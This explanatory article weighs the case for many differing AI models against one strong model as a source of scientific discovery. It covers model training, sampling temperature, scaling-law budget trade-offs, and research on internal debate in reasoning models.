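# Diversity of AI systems as a source of new knowledge: the case for and against many differing models

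## What it means for AI systems to differ

Diversity among AI systems is the extent to which they differ in what they have learned, how they work through a problem and what mistakes they make. This matters because AI has begun to do scientific work. Some philosophers, social scientists and AI developers think discoveries will come from many systems with different training, much as they have come from scientific communities whose members disagree. Others think one strong model, run many times and checked well, will find as much and be easier to test and govern. Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a difference between two systems, which in turn depends on how a language model produces its answers.

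### From text to answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. It uses a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations set by numbers called weights. Each trained set of weights counts as one model. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once. An agent is an instance that can also act by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator.

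Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, divide the making of a model into four stages. The first is pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have been a little likelier. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token: a confident correct guess costs almost nothing, and a token rated nearly impossible costs a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of these adjustable numbers and went through more than 15 trillion tokens. The result reflects the training distribution, meaning the pattern of what is common and what is rare in the data. (It is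 more than a record of the data, because networks generalise. How far they generalise is part of the dispute.)

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity. Post-training, which covers the other three stages, addresses this. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models choose the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, typically in mathematics, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

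When a user asks a question, the system adds it to some standing instructions, splits the combined text into tokens and runs them through the network, which outputs a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. The weights don't change during this process. A prompt changes only the network's input text, and anything the model learned during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

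How the system picks the token matters a good deal here. It could always take the most probable one, but the text then comes out generic and repetitive. Most systems sample instead: they draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the front-runners. If the network gives token $i$ the raw score $u_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ its probability is

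$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for":

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the system nearly always continues with "all", and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature changes how evenly the probability is spread, but the words stay in the order of the network's scores in every row.

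Some developers no longer let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* (2026), the company's service has rejected any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, and the guide recommends prompting to steer behaviour instead. Anthropic also tells users of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. Anyone who wants varied answers from these models therefore has to rely on the default randomness or the prompt.

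### Chance, perspective and constitution

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo distinguish three levels at which AI agents can differ. To illustrate all three, suppose an ecologist asks several agents why flying insects are disappearing from a nature reserve.

The simplest way to get different answers is to run ten instances of one model with the same prompt and rely on chance to vary the output. Seven of the answers might be pesticides from nearby farms, two a warming climate and one street lighting. Singer and Garzino Demo compare this to local search, because if one instance settles on a common misconception, another may escape it by drawing a less probable token. How much this helps depends on how improbable the right answer is. If the model reaches it on average once in a thousand runs, a thousand runs have a 63 per cent chance of producing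 it at least once. If the model reaches it once in a billion runs, the chance is about one in a million. Even when the right answer appears, the ecologist still has to recognise it among the others.

She could also vary the perspective by prompting one instance to reason as a toxicologist and another as a statistician. The statistician's response might include the question of whether somebody moved the traps between surveys, which was missing from all the responses to the ten identical prompts. The weights are the same, but the prompt changes which features of the question most affect the calculation. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of a social crisis, with one agent in the role of a neoclassical economist and another in the role of a political theorist.

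The ecologist could instead consult agents that differ in constitution, meaning different models. Singer and Garzino Demo mainly have in mind differences in data and architecture. A model pretrained mostly on legal texts will relate concepts differently from one pretrained on biology. Architecture is the design of the network. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, but state space models process a sequence with different mathematics, and neurosymbolic systems join a network to formal logic. Elsewhere they add the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is in effect the model's objective. To study the insects, the ecologist might consult an ordinary language model alongside one trained on weather-radar echoes and insect DNA, and another rewarded in training for correctly forecasting next year's catch, whether or not people liked its explanations. The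 radar model might detect a shift in migration that no author has described.

It is less clear how deep a difference of perspective goes. Singer and Garzino Demo write that prompts and roles can bring the benefits of diversity without a second model. But they also warn that a model told to criticise its own work draws on the same probabilities that produced the error, so its internal critics will generally share any gap in its training data. Both statements can be true if a prompt can draw out knowledge that the model has but would not otherwise have used, and cannot supply knowledge that it lacks. The statistician's role works because the model's training text contained plenty about biased samples, but a role alone does not make up for measurements missing from that text.

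Singer and Garzino Demo extend their warning to the misleadingly named "mixture of experts", a design used in many current models. In this design, a routing mechanism sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Singer and Garzino Demo count the whole model as one reasoner because they expect experts trained together on one objective to share blind spots.

The argument for many models depends on epistemic diversity, which is difference in methods, assumptions, knowledge or errors. This has little to do with how varied the answers look. Ten reports that blame pesticides in ten different styles contain one hypothesis. Philosophers of science use a closely related notion, cognitive diversity. The philosopher of science reijulab (2026) explains it as difference in such things as disciplinary background, skills, problem-solving heuristics and search strategy, and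 distinguishes it from demographic differences such as gender, class or nationality.

Differences in errors are the easiest to measure. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 per cent of the questions. If both are wrong on 20 per cent, they fail on exactly the same questions, and asking the second model gives no protection against the first one's mistakes. Error correlation is the extent to which models fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Agents can also differ in method while giving the same answer. Two agents may blame pesticides in almost the same words, one because of toxicity studies and the other after comparing traps upwind and downwind of the farms. Their agreement is still evidence, because the two methods could have failed separately.

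### Where the question came from

The idea that inquirers gain from disagreement is much older than computers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a true belief becomes dead dogma when nobody contests it. In the twentieth century, Paul Feyerabend brought a radical version of this idea to the philosophy of science, arguing that there is no single scientific method and that nobody should discard a theory for good, since it may turn out to be right. Philip Kitcher argued more mildly in 1990 that scientists need not depart from rationality, because a good division of labour among them is enough for the community to do well. Kitcher's paper borrowed modelling techniques from biology and economics and, according to reijulab, launched the field of social epistemology of science. Formal work on diverse groups followed,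 including a much-cited 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

Essayists were the first to apply the idea to AI. In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Another Kind Of Diversity*, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn distinguished "Close AIs", which think more or less as people do, from "Far AIs", whose thinking people cannot understand, and recommended building both. Kosslyn imagined Far AIs that teach themselves on the surface of the moon or at the bottom of ocean trenches. If they still arrived at human mathematics, that would be evidence against the view that people invented it. Kelly (2015), answering the same question in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, guessed that some problems may need "hundreds of different species of minds". Both answers were speculation, unsupported by experiments.

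James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, turned the idea into a research programme. Evans's 2021 lecture, *Designing Alien Artificial Intelligences*, discussed AI that goes beyond human knowledge and reasoning, and a 2023 TEDxChicago talk, *The Case For Alien AI*, called for "an ecology of diverse AIs" instead of a single best one. By then ChatGPT was in general use and the question had become practical. In *Are we making AI too human*, a 2025 episode of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, Evans complained that large language models have no "novel sensory capacity" and expected future models to take in much more than human language. On that view, adding another model trained on the same web pages would not help much.

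In February 2026, Singer and Garzino Demo argued that the whole AI industry focuses on single models. Companies build them, benchmarks rank them, and planners wait for *the* first superintelligence. In March, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, likewise rejected the picture of "a single colossal oracle" and expected intelligence to grow "like a city". But they also reported that the reasoning text of single models such as DeepSeek-R1 takes the form of a debate, in which distinct perspectives question and correct each other, and that this structure accounts for part of those models' advantage on hard problems. Since this debate happens within one set of weights, a reader could accept that good reasoning is plural and social and still see no need for a second model.

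### Two claims

Two separate claims run through this literature, often in the same paragraph.

One claim is that many differing models discover more than one model does. A fair test of whether the differences matter would compare ten models with ten runs of the best single model, using about the same amount of compute. Comparing ten models with a single run would show only that more attempts find more.

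The other claim is that useful new results lie outside the training distribution, among those that the training data made very unlikely or did not cover. This claim is about where discoveries are, so it could be true even if only one model existed.

A person can accept the claim about many models but reject the claim about novelty. Suppose one of the ecologist's models is strong in toxicology and another in climate, and each gives an answer that is ordinary by the standards of its own training data. If the two causes together are killing the insects, combining the answers gives an explanation that neither model would have produced alone, even though neither answer was improbable.

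The opposite combination is just as coherent. Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that a language model trained on the evidence and expert opinion of the late nineteenth century would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. A reader persuaded by this has reason to look for novelty outside the training distribution, but no reason yet to want more models, since ten models from 1900 would all have been trained on the same newspapers. That reader might prefer one strong model and a good verifier, such as an experiment or a proof checker, that reliably tells correct results from wrong ones. Singer and Garzino Demo disagree, and answer the flight example with a team in which some models follow the evidence and others pursue long shots.

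The claim about many models and the claim about novelty also need different evidence. A mixed team, whose agents run on different models, supports the claim about many models if it beats an equally expensive team of instances of the best single model, even if every winning idea was already familiar. A correct result from a single model is relevant to the claim about novelty if the model's training data made that result very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a second model would help.

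## The case for many differing models

People who favor having many models do so for different reasons, and a reader can reject one of their arguments and accept the rest. Singer and Garzino Demo offer the most developed argument, which begins with how scientific communities search.

### What a group can find

Singer and Garzino Demo describe hard problems as having many solutions that look promising but lead nowhere, and nobody can tell in advance which ones those are. An inquirer may improve an idea step by step until no further change seems to help, and still be far from the best answer. They cite the Hong-Page theorem to argue that a colleague who thinks differently may see a next step from the same point. In their example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work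 out the double helix. More runs of one model would supply more starting points, but Singer and Garzino Demo also want different ways of continuing from any given point.

Singer and Garzino Demo use the history of peptic ulcers to argue that a varied group also gives up on ideas more slowly. For decades medicine had two explanations of ulcers, excess stomach acid and bacterial infection. Early studies seemed to favour acid, and in 1954 one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly disappeared, but a few dissenters continued it, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that a tightly connected group with uniform methods amplifies its earliest results, while a more varied group, split into partly independent clusters, keeps studying rival hypotheses long enough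 to test them fairly.

Medicine in 1954 already included many people with different training, but most of them still accepted the wrong answer for thirty years. Variety alone was evidently not enough, and somebody also needed a reason to keep working on an unpopular idea. Singer and Garzino Demo seem to accept this, because they would reward AI agents for diverging and give teams partly conflicting objectives.

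One well-designed system might also be able to do the dissenters' job. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) points out that human scientists typically consider only one hypothesis or a few at a time. A machine can assign probabilities to many hypotheses and choose the experiments that best distinguish between them. Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast genes, worked this way. Such a system would not drop the bacterial hypothesis just because it had become unfashionable. But if the system gave the 1954 study too much weight, every copy of it would make the same mistake.

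The last benefit Singer and Garzino Demo describe is a division of labour between cautious and bold researchers. Being original means being wrong often, which is hard for a researcher who wants above all to be right and so stays close to established results. Few people manage both, so a community divides the work among its members. In an AI version, some clusters of agents would pursue improbable hypotheses, using high temperatures and unusual prompts, and others, perhaps built on formal logic, would check the results. The clusters should not all report to one managing agent, because a risk-averse manager could suppress an improbable idea before other agents had developed it.

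A developer could do much of this with a single model by varying the temperature and prompts, which does not change the weights. The argument for different weights is that outputs from the same weights share blind spots. For this reason, Singer and Garzino Demo do not count mixture-of-experts models or self-critique as real diversity. The experts inside one model share their training, and they process their parts of the input in parallel without responding to one another's work.

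A model that critiques its own answer has the same gaps in its training data as when it wrote the answer, so it probably won't supply missing knowledge. It can still catch slips in reasoning on a second pass, much as people find their own typing errors on rereading.

Singer and Garzino Demo think the argument may be stronger for AI than for people. Human teams whose members think differently suffer from misunderstandings and bad feeling, but models with different architectures have no personal conflicts. Pursuing an unpopular hypothesis for years can harm a scientist's career, while having a model do it takes fairly little computing time. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect varied teams of models to explain their answers better. Nobody can work out a model's reasons from its weights, but when several models have to defend their answers against each other, the record of the debate contains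 evidence and objections that a scientist can assess.

### Copies and colleagues

Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much longer history. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then put some of that intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Language models learn from the written record of this exchange, and Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from combining models and people into richer societies.

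They add that the debates inside reasoning models grew when developers rewarded base models purely for accurate reasoning, although nobody had trained for debate.

Like those debates, the history is a good argument for many agents but provides little evidence on whether they should be different models. A few episodes from evolution and history cannot show what mixture of members works best. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, starts copies of itself, gives them subtasks and recombines the results. The copies would all have the same weights. Evans and colleagues also compare agent institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Nearly all of this would also apply to a million instances of one excellent model.

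In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a podcast episode from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company SSI, what science would gain from a million copies of Sutskever on a server. Sutskever first said "I don't know", then predicted diminishing returns, because a research effort needs people who think differently. This is an experienced researcher's intuition, and Sutskever offered no measurements to support it.

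Sutskever also attributed the resemblance between different companies' models to pretraining on the same data. He said differences begin to appear only in post-training, where each company chooses its own reinforcement learning. Competition is one possible remedy. If several agents work on a problem and can see what the others are doing, each has an incentive to try an approach that nobody has taken. If this works, it might also work with instances of a single model.

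Patel questioned whether companies would specialise, arguing that the first to build a system that learns on the job as people do could put an instance into every occupation, and no second company would be needed. Sutskever called this a valid argument but expected firms to invest heavily in separate niches that rivals would not want to learn from scratch. Even in Patel's scenario, the company would soon own many different models if each instance's weights changed as it learned its trade.

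Similar inquirers also provide weaker confirmation of each other's findings. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators come to trust each other's findings more, even as their confirmations become less informative. A laboratory that repeats another's result with the same instruments and assumptions may be reproducing the laboratory conditions and learning little about nature. King points out that ten papers analysing the same dataset are not ten independent confirmations. Something similar presumably applies to ten models with largely the same pretraining data.

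Duede and Evans also see a drawback to too much diversity. A scientist who cannot follow a colleague's methods has no direct reason to believe the results, so a field needs some sameness before its members can use each other's work. If the same is true of AI, the best team would be somewhat less varied than it could be.

### Searching where scientists do not

Evans's case for "alien" AI starts from statistics about past discoveries. In the TEDx talk, Evans described a model that predicted more than 90 per cent of new combinations of ideas in science but missed the most important ones.

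The study behind this, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023), used about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. It treated each paper as a link joining all of its keywords in one network and all the journals it cited in another. A model used data from earlier years to build a map that placed items close together if they tended to occur together. It then rated a new combination as likely if its parts were close together and already popular, and as surprising if they were not.

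When given one keyword combination from a real paper or patent and one random combination, the model picked out the real one at least 95 per cent of the time. This task is easier than the talk suggests, and much easier than predicting next year's papers.

Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals were among the most-cited tenth of their year, about five times the rate for random papers. The researchers' backgrounds also mattered. Unusual careers and unusual teams helped somewhat, but the best predictor was an expedition, in which researchers from one field published a solution for readers in a distant one. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to become hits.

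There are two reasons for caution. Citations measure attention, and prize committees have different tastes. Nobel-winning papers had surprising contents but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. The more serious problem is that the data include only published ideas. Most strange combinations that failed in the laboratory were never published, so the fivefold advantage does not show how often a strange idea succeeds.

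Evans responded to these results by building a system that searches where human experts do not. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, first had to predict where the experts would search. They built a network of papers that linked materials, authors and useful properties, such as converting heat to electricity or treating a particular disease. A simulated walker starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, moves to a material or an author in that paper, picks another paper containing that material or author, and repeats the process. Materials that often appear near the property on these walks are ones its researchers are likely to come across through reading or a colleague. The system lists the 50 closest materials as its predictions.

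Using papers published before 2001, this method predicted which energy materials scientists would report by the end of 2018, with about twice the precision of an earlier method that learned from the wording of abstracts. For drugs against 100 diseases, the gain was 43 per cent. For COVID-19, 36 to 38 per cent of its candidates entered clinical trials within a year, against 10 per cent for the earlier method. (The "up to 400%" improvement in the paper's abstract appears to refer to this nearly fourfold ratio.) Entering a trial shows only that researchers thought a drug worth testing, which is what the system had to predict.

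Sourati and Evans then turned the system round. For each material they calculated how plausible it was, judging by how closely the literature's wording associates it with the property, and how far it lay from the property through the network of authors. With both quantities on a common scale, the combined score is in outline

$$(1-|\beta|)\times \text{plausibility} + \beta \times \text{distance from experts}$$

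At $\beta = 0$ the system considers only plausibility. Negative values steer it towards ideas experts would think of anyway, and positive values steer it towards ideas they would miss. At $\beta = 1$ it ignores plausibility and can propose nonsense.

As $\beta$ rose, fewer of the suggestions appeared in later papers, and for most properties, those that did appear took longer. This confirms that the system was avoiding ideas scientists were likely to pursue, but not that its suggestions were good. Since most of the suggestions had never been tested, Sourati and Evans scored them with theoretical models. For materials that turn heat into electricity, they used a calculated measure of electrical performance, and for drugs, the closeness of drug and disease in a network of interacting proteins. The average scores rose above the average for published discoveries, then collapsed when $\beta$ was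 near 0.4, well above the value at which the suggestions stopped matching what scientists went on to publish. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3.

In the talk, Evans said that these discoveries appear more successful on average than those human scientists publish. The evidence is calculated scores, and laboratory tests could give different results. The journal version of *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* has such scores for only 176 of the 400 diseases it covers. The system also considers only one kind of discovery, that a known material has a known property.

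The system is only mildly alien, since at the recommended settings it gives most of the weight to plausibility, which it works out from papers written by human scientists. It mainly connects fields whose members don't talk to each other, as the information scientist Don Swanson did by hand in 1986 when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through separate literatures on blood viscosity. This supports looking where other researchers aren't, but it supports using many models only indirectly, in that one unusual system adds variety to a group of human researchers.

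### Models that ask

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks current models are too obedient. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Wolf responded to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of discovery into five or ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf drew on personal experience, having been an excellent student who could guess the exam questions in advance, but then a mediocre researcher who could invent little that was not already in a book.

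Wolf infers that breakthroughs require a different skill from answering questions well. Copernicus put the sun at the centre against everything astronomers of the time taught. Biologists had known CRISPR for decades as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Benchmarks reward models for finding answers the examiners already have, and developers train assistants to comply. Wolf would rather test a model on a recent discovery missing from its training data, to see whether it begins to ask the right questions.

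Wolf tried to rule out some counterexamples in advance. Wolf considered AlphaGo's celebrated move 37, from its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a top student's answer to a problem defined by the rules of Go. Wolf also expected AI to produce unusually elegant proofs soon, but did not count those as paradigm shifts either. Wolf thought an Einstein-level achievement would be closer to inventing Go, and repeated the comparison to Fortune (2025) that June.

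Wolf's 2025 claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts has dated. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a September 2026 survey of AI systems that do research, lists finding links between established concepts among their strengths. But it also describes them as limited in making profound conceptual leaps, so the core of Wolf's complaint still holds.

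The importance of that complaint depends on how much of science consists of leaps. A commentary published by O'Reilly accepts Wolf's argument but adds that much good science is what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which extends and tests existing theories. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, needed Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse to test it.

A single model willing to question accepted knowledge would satisfy Wolf, provided it questioned the right things. But textbooks are usually right, so a model that often doubts them will usually be wrong when it does, and would need more careful models to catch its mistakes. Wolf's complaint becomes an argument for a mixed team when combined with Singer and Garzino Demo's division of labour.

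### Knowledge that stays local

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, gives a reason to have many models even if one were cleverer than all the others. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A shopkeeper knows which goods to put by the door this week, and a chef knows when a sauce is right. Much of this knowledge is tacit, it changes constantly, and it differs from one shop or kitchen to the next. On this view, central planning failed because planners, however intelligent, could not collect such knowledge, and a single model trained in one place and then frozen has the same problem. The company wants organisations to adjust the weights of their own models as they learn.

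The argument makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where intelligence alone is enough because the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant facts are known only to particular people. This is a large concession for a case about discovery, because mathematics is the field in which results are easiest to check. The argument then depends on how far the other sciences are like cooking, where goals are less fixed and harder to state and some relevant facts are known only to particular people.

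Laboratory biology relies partly on local knowledge. King quotes an instruction from a yeast protocol to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight". Overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and the shaking could be at 20 revolutions per minute or 400. These choices can change the result, and people who work in the laboratory know what to do. But King proposes writing protocols in formal languages that a machine can execute, which would turn this local knowledge into something any model could use. If this succeeds widely, Thinking Machines' premise will become weaker as more protocols are converted.

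Thinking Machines makes a similar argument about values. Each large developer uses its last model to generate training data and rewards for the next, so the new model inherits the old one's character, and every customer gets it. Prompts change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits, so the company thinks people who want a model with their own values need access to its weights. Thinking Machines builds tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it openly says that it benefits when customers make use of what sets them apart. That is a reason to look for independent evidence that customised models do better, but the essay offers little. Its main example is Toyota, which brought craftsmen back to its production line in 2014.

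### Premises that could fail

No experiment could refute the view that people in different places should decide for themselves what AI is for. Most of the other premises are empirical, and some are already in doubt.

The argument about search depends on there being many misleading partial solutions to a problem. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) warns that science is not always like this. In some fields, one theory explains clearly more than its rivals, and a team of similar inquirers loses little by going straight to it. Similar inquirers may settle too early on a mediocre theory in fields where many theories predict about equally well. The paper leaves the value of diversity in these fields as a question for future experiments.

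The case for many models also requires them to have different ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), researchers asked current models for hypotheses that would extend papers in materials science. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, while ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. Singer and Garzino Demo could fairly reply that they want models with different data and architectures, which those ten may not have had. But then their case depends on somebody paying to build such models and making them good enough to be worth consulting.

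A varied team also has to recognise its best ideas. Singer and Garzino Demo write that a properly designed group would let the successful ideas through and filter out the others, but they don't describe how it would tell them apart. The bacterial hypothesis was accepted because Marshall and Warren produced conclusive evidence. When such evidence is out of reach, a more varied team mostly produces a longer list of wrong answers to reject.

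## The case for one strong and predictable model

Much of the case against relying on many models comes from writing about other subjects, such as how fast AI will improve or how neural networks represent the world. Together, these arguments suggest that a developer should put its whole budget into one model and run many instances of it to get any variety it needs.

### What splitting a budget costs

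A company that trains ten models can spend only a tenth as much on each. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, provide a way to estimate the cost. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the loss, which is the average penalty per token when a model predicts text. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training data, they found

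$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so a model with a tenth of the compute can have about a third of the weights and a third of the data. Here is what happens to the budget of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, when a developer divides it equally:

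| Number of models | Weights in each | Tokens for each | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| 2 | 49 billion | 990 billion | 1.96 |
| 10 | 22 billion | 443 billion | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 |

The difference in loss between one model and ten is 0.10. Because loss is logarithmic, this means the large model gives the correct next token about 11 per cent more probability on average, which multiplies to a factor of about 27,000 over a passage of 100 tokens. Splitting the budget between two models raises the loss much less. The formula describes each model working alone, so it leaves out whatever ten models might gain by combining their answers.

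In a 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei defended a hypothesis from 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. These include the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and an objective that can keep driving improvement. On this view, variety belongs in the training data. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow range of literary text, generalised poorly, and that good generalisation began with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as companies extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

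Sutskever was less convinced in the 2025 interview with Patel, calling scaling a low-risk way for companies to invest. This helps explain scaling's popularity but doesn't make it the best route to discovery. Sutskever also pointed out that pretraining data is finite, and did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The formula partly supports this. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.82, and with the same data no increase in size could bring the loss below 1.77. A developer in that position would lose little by spending spare compute on a second model, although that model would probably learn from the same text.

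A compromise that takes less compute might be to pretrain once and then give several copies different post-training. Sutskever thinks companies' models start to diverge at that stage. But he also said, based on posts on Twitter, that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, each extra branch could also take a lot of compute.

Amodei was most confident about tasks whose results can be verified, and the mathematical discoveries later in 2026 fit that expectation. He had a little more doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. Advocates of many models are mostly interested in fundamental discoveries.

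### Many copies of one model

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of powerful AI from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could do unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

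A user could give the instances in such a country different evidence, assign some to attack a theory that others defend, or start each from a different hypothesis. The instances would also have less trouble understanding each other than human specialists do. Patel noted that copies can share what they learn, and Duede and Evans's point that scientists need common methods to use each other's work also supports using copies.

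Amodei's definition allows more variety among models than the slogan suggests. It includes "several interacting models" and groups of copies fine-tuned for particular tasks. Those groups would count as different models because fine-tuning changes the weights, though they would share their pretraining. The disagreement with Singer and Garzino Demo is therefore mainly about how much a team gains from members with different data or architectures from the start.

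Whether one strong model is enough depends on which problems it can never solve. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance per run of solving each of 90 problems, and no chance on ten others. Fifty runs per problem will probably solve 89 or all 90 of the first group, but even fifty thousand would solve none of the other ten. A weaker model that can solve only 60 of the hundred is still worth consulting if those 60 include some of the ten. A defender of the single model can reply that better training keeps shrinking the group of unsolvable problems, so a weaker model has less and less to contribute.

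In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, a response to Wolf's complaint about "yes-men on servers", Siegler describes training on nearly the whole internet as an extreme version of groupthink, which may be so extreme that many of the usual worries no longer apply. This makes some sense, because groupthink usually involves people who have shut out opposing views, and a model trained on the internet has absorbed most of them. It is harder to get those views back out of the model. Patel thought that raising the temperature just produces gibberish, and wanted AI agents to differ in their prejudices and ideas, as scientists do.

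### Debate within a single model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, provide the evidence behind the claim that single models reason by internal debate. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary assistants. Each reasoning model shared a base model with one of the assistants. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the reasoning text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

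DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its relative to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective, even after allowing for its longer reasoning. The four assistants rarely did either, whatever their size. On one chemistry problem, R1's text included the objection that a compound was "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". The relative's text contained no corrections and reached a wrong answer.

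These counts depend on one model's judgement of another's text. To test that judgement, Kim and colleagues gave the judging model 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 per cent when there were four.

To test whether the conversation affects accuracy, Kim and colleagues then intervened inside a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable kinds of text. One feature is active on words like "Oh!" when a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. They strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the goal is to make a target number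 from a few given numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Pushing the model towards surprise raised its accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. All four conversational behaviours increased, but so did checking results against the target and backtracking from dead ends. In a statistical model, these habits accounted for part of the gain. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy only to 23.8 per cent, so the feature seems to have contributed little to the unaltered model's success. The experiment shows that a push towards surprise can help a model solve puzzles, but it doesn't separate the benefit of differing viewpoints from the benefit of checking one's work.

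In another experiment, a small base model was rewarded only for correct Countdown answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps, and self-questioning and conflicts of perspective became more common, though neither was directly rewarded. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Kim and colleagues also trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on monologues, before reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version of one model had reached 38 per cent accuracy and the monologue version 28 per cent. For a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. However, the first model eventually caught up with its dialogue version even without this preparation.

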